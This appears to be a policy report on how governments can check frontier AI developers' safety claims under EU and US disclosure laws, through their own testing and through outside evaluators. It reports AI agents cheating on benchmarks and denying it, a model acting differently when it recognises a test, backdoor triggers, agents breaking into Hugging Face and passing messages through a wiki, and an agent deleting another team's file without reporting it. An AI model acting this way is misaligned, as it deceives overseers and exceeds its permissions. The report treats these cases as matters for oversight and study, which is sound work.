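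Suppose an official initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a certain test result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One such result raises the probability that the claim is true to 80 per cent. Three independent results raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is about 98 per cent. If the three documents all repeat the same result, the probability is still 80 per cent. An official who treated them as three independent results would put the chance that the claim is false at about 2 per cent instead of 20.

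An official can correct for this by counting tests instead of documents. For each important claim, the official can write down who ran the test, on which version of which model, and when. Two documents with the same entries count as one piece of evidence. Two different tests that share a weakness, such as the same set of questions, count for more than one test but less than two.

When the International AI Safety Report repeats a developer's result, it adds a comparison with other research. On biological weapons, it compares Anthropic's trial with earlier studies that found little or no effect, and explains that those studies were small and soon out of date. A ministry that read only the Claude Opus 4 system card could easily have missed this disagreement. The comparison is a reason to trust the report's account of the debate, but it is not a new measurement.

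### A health ministry considers a new model

Suppose Kenya's health ministry is considering GPT-6 Astra for a text-message service that answers patients' questions in English and Kiswahili. The International AI Safety Report appeared seven months before the model, but it can help the ministry decide what to ask.

| The ministry's question | What the report offers | What the ministry still needs |
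|---|---|---|
| Will it give dangerous medical advice? | Evidence that earlier models did, even after passing medical exams | Astra's error rate on questions that Kenyan patients ask |
| Will it work in Kiswahili? | Evidence that models do worse in languages with little digital text | Results for Astra in Kiswahili |
| Will people notice its mistakes? | Early evidence that users trust fluent, confident answers too readily | A trial with Kenyan patients and nurses |
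| Can outsiders manipulate it? | An explanation of prompt injection and the limits of defences | Tests of the supplier's finished product |
| What happens to patients' data? | Little, because the 2026 edition no longer covers privacy as a topic | The contract and the supplier's privacy terms |

The report also helps the ministry judge how strong the evidence is. There is good evidence for the language problem. The report cites a study of 83 languages that found much weaker performance in those with few digital resources, and another in which models answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture correctly but only 12 per cent about Ethiopian culture. These results concern older models, and neither study gives a figure for medical advice in Kiswahili. They justify demanding a Kiswahili test, but not assuming that Astra would fail it. The same caution applies to the figure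 of 19 per cent for potentially harmful medical answers.

There is less evidence about other risks. If the supplier proposed a service in which several AI agents booked appointments and passed messages to one another, the ministry would learn from the report that errors can spread between agents, but that there is little evidence on how often this happens in real services.

The International AI Safety Report found that no combination of methods made AI reliable enough for critical uses, and that people still had to verify its output in fields such as medicine. The ministry could reasonably make human review a condition of the contract, and ask the supplier for newer evidence if it wanted that condition relaxed. It could also start with a small pilot, which the report describes as a way to find failures before wider use. The report doesn't show whether Astra is better than a rival product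 or good enough to buy. OpenAI's system card does include health scores for Astra, but they don't settle the Kiswahili question either.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that the report and the AI safety institutes concentrate on frontier models and neglect the systems that poorer countries already use. They counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years, while researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. One unpublished audit by their organisation, Eticas, found that a system scoring 3.9 million children for welfare risk in practice detected poverty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard wrongly describe the report as a product of the international network of institutes, but they are right about its focus.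 Bengio and colleagues could reply that their mandate is the frontier of general-purpose AI, and that they deliberately narrowed the 2026 edition to complement work such as the UN panel's. That is a fair defence, but a government that uses an algorithm to assess children still needs someone to audit it.

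## What do EU and US state disclosure laws give other countries?

AISI and the International AI Safety Report depend on what developers agree to share. The European Union and California can compel developers to disclose information, and disclosure laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws apply to companies whose models people in Kenya and Chile use. But developers must publish only some of the documents the laws require. Others go only to a regulator, or only to companies that build products on the model.

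### Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A Kenyan official could use this summary to judge whether the developer gathered much text from Kenyan websites, but not to judge how well the model answers in Kiswahili.

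The developer must also write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and the European AI Office can request this documentation. A third document goes to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a standard form for this information, covering licensing, intended uses, datasets, computing power and energy. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice keep the form for at least ten years. The code encourages but does not require them to publish it.

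A Kenyan software company that sells its product in the EU can probably get the downstream document. A company that serves only Kenyan hospitals has no clear right to it, but may receive the same file because the developer has little reason to write another. Either company may have to keep the contents confidential, even from the health ministry. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from providing the technical and downstream documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

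Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets extra duties for developers of models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Article 55 does not require the developer to publish any test results.

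### The Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, specifies documents that developers can use to meet their duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk and give it to the AI Office.

The Model Report must include information that system cards often leave out. The developer must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and list the conditions that would invalidate that justification. For GPT-6 Astra, the public saw only a summary of the internal Safeguards Report behind OpenAI's release decision. The developer must also explain how it scored each relevant test, how it drew out the model's best performance and, where possible, how humans perform on it.

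The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and can ask for more. The samples can reveal a badly designed test, like the protein-binding test that OpenAI had to retire. If a flaw is visible in one transcript in ten, five random samples have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one transcript that shows it, and thirty have a 96 per cent chance.

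In the file, the developer describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. In its separate Safety and Security Framework, it estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk. A cyber agency in Nairobi or Santiago would probably value these forecasts most, because they could arrive before the next release. But the developer can remove sensitive commercial information from anything it publishes, and that likely includes its plans for future models.

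Developers must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report with its justification without delay. The full report for a model released on 1 September 2026 could arrive as late as 22 September. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires. This exception could matter for American companies, given that the White House earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI.

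The developer must update the report before it releases a deliberate change that undermines the original justification. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month. These requirements are stricter than usual system card practice, although the developer can reuse earlier assessments it still considers appropriate.

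The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The code sets no separate deadline for the summary, and it doesn't require a summary at all for a model that meets the code's criteria for being as safe as an earlier one. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 already contain far more, so the EU's public requirement adds little for models with good cards.

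### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine developers for refusing access to a model or giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

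The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one, mostly companies that were not already in informal talks with the office. Recipients with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. The Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a formal request.

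By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, although no EU government had been able to test Mythos Preview in the spring. The Commission's new powers may have helped, but Cornelißen does not report that it used them to obtain this access. The AI Office also has limited capacity to test models itself. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

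The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities.

Two incidents in 2026 show how little of this reaches the public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the matter for weeks. The Commission said on 7 September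 that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but it would not give the filing date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported promptly.

### The 2026 amendments and the signatories

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, left Articles 53, 55 and 78 unchanged (EUR-Lex). The rules on who receives which document are therefore the same. The law removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to extend a code of practice to every developer in the EU, so the Model Report remains a commitment only for developers who sign the code.

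The amendments delay rules that matter more to foreign buyers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess students or job applicants, now have until December 2027 to comply, or August 2028 if their AI is part of a regulated product. If Chile's education ministry wanted to ask suppliers for the documentation European schools would receive, it may have to wait more than a year.

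The amendments also widen the AI Office's powers over products that a developer builds on its own model. The office can inspect a company's premises in the EU and copy its records. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but it must publish the main content of its decisions on violations, including the company's name and any penalty. Foreign governments will be able to read what it publishes, but they will learn of a problem only after the investigation.

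The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which requires Model Reports. Meta refused to sign the code at all, according to TechInformed. The list includes no Chinese developer. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act if they sell in the EU, but they can demonstrate compliance in another way. A government whose contractors build on Alibaba's Qwen models therefore cannot assume that a Model Report exists.

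Buyers should also check which code a supplier means, because more than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code, unrelated to Model Reports, on labelling AI-generated content.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has stricter rules for "large" developers, whose annual revenue is above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published on Public.Law, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds and what it does when a model reaches one. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

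The second public document is the transparency report. The developer must post it before making a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*. Under SB 53, a system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so developers must now publish some of what they once published voluntarily.

Every transparency report must state the model's release date, intended uses, general restrictions on use and supported languages. A Kenyan buyer can check whether the developer lists Kiswahili, but the law does not require developers to test the model in any language. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

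SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crimes such as cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. A company can comply without publishing anything about whether its chatbot gives wrong medical advice or how it treats children.

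Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another schedule they have given the office. Because internal use comes before release, these summaries could be among the earliest official warnings about a new model, but they are confidential.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports through California's public-records law. The office may share them with the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each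 year. A foreign agency could use it to follow trends but not to identify the model that caused an incident.

The EU and California also require developers to report different incidents, so an event could be reportable under one law but not the other. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that the two laws define harms differently and that neither requires developers to report near misses. The EU code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories who report a serious incident to include patterns in near misses that may be connected to it.

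Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. A foreign reader can therefore see that something is missing. But developers would have good reason to redact details of an attack that works against widely used software, and a foreign cyber agency might need those details.

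### The first year of compliance

SB 53 has mostly formalised what the large developers already did. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework written specifically for the law and continued to publish system cards. The clearest change since then is that the large American developers now mostly publish their cards on time.

The best-known alleged breach is OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 with that release. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only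 if the model could also work autonomously over long periods.

The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. The law makes developers keep promises they write themselves, and vague promises are harder to break than precise ones. But the Midas Project made its case without access to the model, by comparing OpenAI's published framework with what the company had published about the release. A government agency in Santiago could make the same comparison and send its findings to California's Attorney General.

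### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Other governments will be able to read the frameworks, but the shorter deadline will help them only if New York shares the incident reports.

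The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and that the audits will not start until 2028. An auditor could check whether a company followed its framework. Outsiders can currently infer this only from published documents. How much the audits help other countries will depend on how much of each one becomes public.

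Auditors may start sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The accord is between American companies and their own government, so unless the auditors' findings are published, a ministry abroad will know only that an audit took place.

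### Does liability make the public documents more credible?

California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These rules and penalties give a foreign reader some reason to trust a developer's claim that, for example, its model stayed below its threshold for biological weapons.

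The protection does not cover statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith, so an honest mistake in a badly designed test would probably go unpunished. The law would also be hard to use against a summary that leaves out an unfavourable result printed elsewhere in the same card, as Anthropic's summary did for Mythos 5. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so a Kenyan ministry that relied on a false statement could not sue under it.

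California's maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for these companies. It is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is at least 3 per cent, and it rises with turnover. But the EU's rule against misleading answers applies to what a developer tells the Commission, while California's prohibition applies to what it tells the public. A foreign government can therefore usually read only the documents covered by the weaker penalty.

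The EU's rules may still improve public documents indirectly, because the AI Office may notice if a developer's system card contradicts its Model Report to the office. The Commission could then ask questions that a reader in Nairobi would not know to ask. However, neither law guarantees that a model is safe. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) describes its aim as more transparency and acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

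### Do EU requirements spread to other countries?

A country that never sees a Model Report could still benefit if developers make their models safer everywhere to satisfy the EU. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded that parts of the proposed AI Act would spread, both because companies would change the products they sell abroad and because other governments would copy the rules. They expected the product changes to be especially likely among large American companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can test that prediction yet because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules.

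Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, is more sceptical. When the EU introduced its data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and keeping a weaker version for other markets made no economic sense. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, at little extra cost. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because EU rules may eventually require changes to the models themselves.

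Iradukunda (2025) is more hopeful about the code of practice. Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, and that developers that sign the code would apply it worldwide because making a different model for each market would be expensive.

These arguments are largely compatible, because a developer can sell the same safe model in two countries but explain it properly in only one. If it trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, Kenyans will probably get that protection too, but they will not automatically get the test results that show how well the training works. Iradukunda's argument is also weaker for safeguards outside the model. A developer could vary its filters by country without training a new model, just as Anthropic filters Fable more strictly than Mythos.

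Christoph's argument applies best to documents for customers and regulators. A developer can easily confine a full Model Report to one market because it sends the report directly to the AI Office. But it gains little by hiding a public web page from readers in Chile, and anyone can already read California's transparency reports online.

How firmly the EU will enforce its rules is also uncertain. Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Commission has since sent its first requests for documents and publicly mentioned possible recalls. This is a stronger start than Leicht's argument might suggest, but requesting documents is much easier than ordering an American company to withdraw its best model.

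### What Kenya or Chile could obtain

Article 78 of the AI Act requires European authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. It allows the Commission and member states to share such information with a foreign regulator where necessary, if they have an arrangement with that regulator that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Kenya or Chile would need such an arrangement and would still have to persuade the Europeans to share a particular document, because the article gives them no right to receive it.

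Asking the developer may be easier, because Article 78 restricts the authorities that receive a Model Report, not the company that wrote it. A developer that has prepared the report for the EU could produce a shorter version for Chile with little extra work. It might reasonably leave out its future plans and any details that would help an attacker. A ministry about to sign a large contract has the best chance of getting this version, because it can make the document a condition of the purchase.

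Foreign organisations may also be able to use the AI Office's new complaint channel. 高 reports that any person or organisation can complain about suspected violations within the office's exclusive responsibility. A complaint could prompt an investigation, but it does not entitle the complainant to see the evidence.

| Document | Who receives it | When | Availability to Kenya or Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
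| EU training-content summary | Public | When the model goes on the EU market | Can read |
| EU technical documentation | AI Office | On request | Only by agreement with the EU or the developer |
| EU downstream documentation | Companies building on the model | When they plan to integrate it | Perhaps through a supplier, if its contract allows |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | By market release, or up to 15 business days later | Only by agreement with the EU or the developer |
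| Summary of the Model Report | Public, where necessary | No separate deadline | Can read, if the developer publishes one |
| EU serious incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only by agreement with the EU or the developer |
| California framework | Public | Reviewed every year | Can read |
| California transparency report | Public | By the model's release | Can read, with redactions |
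| California summary of internal-use risks | State emergency office | Usually every three months | Only if the developer shares it |
| California incident report | State emergency office | Usually within 15 days | Anonymous annual summary from 2027 |
| New York framework | Public | From 1 January 2027 | Can read |
| New York incident report | State authorities | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Only if the state or the developer shares it |
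| Illinois independent audit | Depends on the publication rules | Every year from 2028 | Can read any part that becomes public |
| Audit under the White House accord | The company, at a minimum | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Only if someone publishes or shares it |

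## How can a government check a developer's claims without the weights?

A ministry in Nairobi or Santiago will seldom see an EU Model Report, but it can still check some of what a developer claims. The simplest checks need only an analyst with time to read. Testing the product also takes an account and a modest budget. To check claims about a model's full abilities, a government has to rely on outside evaluators with deeper access or wait until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Cryptographers are also working on ways to prove that a particular model gave a particular answer.

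### Checking documents against each other

An analyst can begin by breaking a system card into separate claims. For each one, the analyst notes the exact wording, which version the developer tested, whether the safeguards were on, the language of the test, the number of trials and who ran the test. Some entries will stay blank. If a card calls a model robust but reports no test of robustness, the government should treat the word as the developer's opinion.

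The analyst can compare the card's tests with those in the developer's previous card. A lower score, a missing test or a new scoring method is a reason to write to the developer. The Norwegian analysis of the Fable 5 card used this method, and its strongest finding was that the card's summary was more reassuring than the tables below it.

Results from outsiders can change what a score means even if the developer reported it correctly. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, "saturated" because the model passed nearly all of it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such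 as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test software. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1 per cent.

Anthropic's card reported no audit for cheating, but that does not show that Opus 4.6 cheated in Anthropic's tests, where it may have had no internet connection. Outside checks have also produced conflicting results, and NIST had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of Cybench logs. Still, an analyst who has read Kouremetis knows to ask Anthropic whether anyone read the transcripts.

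A government cannot learn what a developer left out by reading its public documents. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might plausibly be above two. The public statement was defensible, but comparing public documents would not have revealed Anthropic's doubt. Outsiders learned of it because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had read both versions.

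### Testing through an ordinary account

A ministry with an account can test claims about how the released product behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a supplier tells Kenya's health ministry that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers. The ministry could collect questions that patients ask in Kiswahili, send them to the version the supplier would deploy, and have nurses read the answers.

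If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred clean answers therefore support only a claim of "below 3 per cent". To support the supplier's claim of 0.5 per cent, the ministry needs about 600 clean answers. If one of the 600 is dangerous, the upper bound rises to about 0.8 per cent. To support 0.5 per cent with one failure, the ministry would have needed about 950 trials. It should choose the number of trials before it starts, because a tester who keeps going until the result looks good is more likely to get that result by luck.

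Refuting a claim often takes less testing than confirming it. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 gave harmless answers to 99.34 per cent of single risky prompts about suicide and self-harm. A ministry could send the model 600 comparable prompts in Kiswahili. If the model did equally well, the ministry should see about four failures, and would see ten or more less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten failures would therefore give it good reason to think that the published figure does not hold in Kiswahili.

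The calculation assumes that the prompts are varied and that the graders are right. Asking the same question 600 times would show little beyond how the model answers that question. If the nurses miss one dangerous answer in five, finding none in 600 supports only an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent on the rate of dangerous answers. Using an AI model as the grader would save money, but in the international network's test of AI agents, the grading models disagreed with human reviewers especially often in Kiswahili.

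To test the right product, the ministry should also use the supplier's own standing instructions and filters, connect from Kenya, and record the model's version and the date. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can repeat a test only if the developer keeps the same version available after releasing newer ones. A contract can require this, or at least notice of a change so that the ministry can run its 600 questions again.

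### Where clean trials are no help

For a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers, the same rule requires about 300,000 trials without a failure, far more than a team of nurses can read. At that rate, a national service that answers a million questions a month would still produce about ten failures every month.

More trials do not help if the model behaves differently in testing than in real use. A model that recognises a test may be more careful during it. Someone may also have trained the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase that testers are unlikely to try. Testers also cannot rely on the model to admit misbehaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models AISI caught cheating on cyber tasks in July 2026 would not admit it when asked.

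The ministry's 600 questions can show how often ordinary patients would get dangerous advice, but not how long a determined attacker would need to get past the safeguards, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random. A national cyber agency trying to find the limits of what the model can do will mostly get refusals. The developer may also suspend an account that sends hundreds of questions about weapons, so a government should arrange such tests with the company first.

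For a restricted model such as Claude Mythos 5.1, most governments cannot run even one trial. They need someone else to have looked.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team inside the company was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

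METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the acceleration came from AI itself. It concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

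Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It thought this might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. With a range this wide, a government can conclude that progress has probably sped up, but it should not plan around exactly a doubling.

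Outsiders cannot redo most of the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep its confidential information from speeding up competitors, which is plausible because an account of what makes a leading company faster would be useful to its rivals. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An outside official can therefore see which conclusions have to be taken on trust, which most redacted documents do not show.

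METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

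An earlier review shows that an evaluator can add useful evidence even when it agrees with the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A ministry that read only Anthropic's report would therefore have had inadequate grounds for the same conclusion. METR also published its review of the original text next to a version that anticipated Anthropic's changes, so readers could see what the criticism had altered.

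Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic states that evaluators should be experts and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the arrangement will produce meaningful oversight. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in November is a good sign, but one case doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a product launch.

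This evidence helps governments most with planning. A cyber agency that expects capabilities to improve twice as fast should review its advice more often. But a health ministry choosing a chatbot learns almost nothing from METR's assessment, because METR did not test medical answers.

### Gray Swan's public tracker

The testing company Gray Swan has taken a broader and shallower approach. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that compares models on the same safety tests. The site contains 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and run them on new releases. The results below are for three models from mid-November, and lower is better in every column.

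| Model | Attempts that got past chemical-weapons safeguards | Attempts that got past biological-weapons safeguards | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The cheating test would interest any government that wants AI agents to do office work. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per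 cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

Chance could not plausibly explain a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent, but it could easily explain one between 0.8 and 1.1. Five repeats of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, so a single instance of cheating would give a score of 0.8 per cent. Gray Swan must have made more runs than that, because 125 equally weighted runs cannot produce a score of 1.1, but the two GPT models may still differ by only a few runs. This evidence does not justify a ministry writing a tender that favours one over the other.

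The tracker's scores also apply only to the situations that Gray Swan built. A model that is honest about tidying a shared disk can still take unauthorised actions in a hacking exercise. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series as the tracker's leader, carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than older OpenAI models.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test or judging the quality of the questions. Outsiders can still compare a developer's claims with Gray Swan's results. Gray Swan tests models as they are released, which requires little special access, so the results show how well a product's safeguards hold rather than the most the underlying model could do.

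Gray Swan also has commercial ties to some of the developers it ranks. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead the cheating table, both use its tests in their system cards. The change log for 2 December lists a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark, which suggests that Meta contributed to it in some way. The same entry adds a result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently Gray Swan's own product. These ties don't show that any score is wrong, but a government that wants to quote the ranking should first read Gray Swan's independence policy and ask who paid for the relevant benchmark.

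### Access, assurance and independence

An official who reads an outside evaluation needs to know how much the evaluator could see. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, a version without refusals, filters on or off | Standing instructions, broad training topics, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 working days |
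| AL2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Internal states and full access to the filters | Full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest access level AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. An ordinary API account gives less access than AL1. In January 2026, they thought developers could already offer AL2 safely, and they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3 on a closed model or had more than 20 working days. METR had much longer, at eleven weeks, but it was studying a company's rate of progress, so its visit doesn't fit neatly into levels designed for tests of dangerous abilities.

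Even a small amount of internal information can help. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. A yes-or-no statement like this is easy for the developer to give and would be embarrassing to get wrong.

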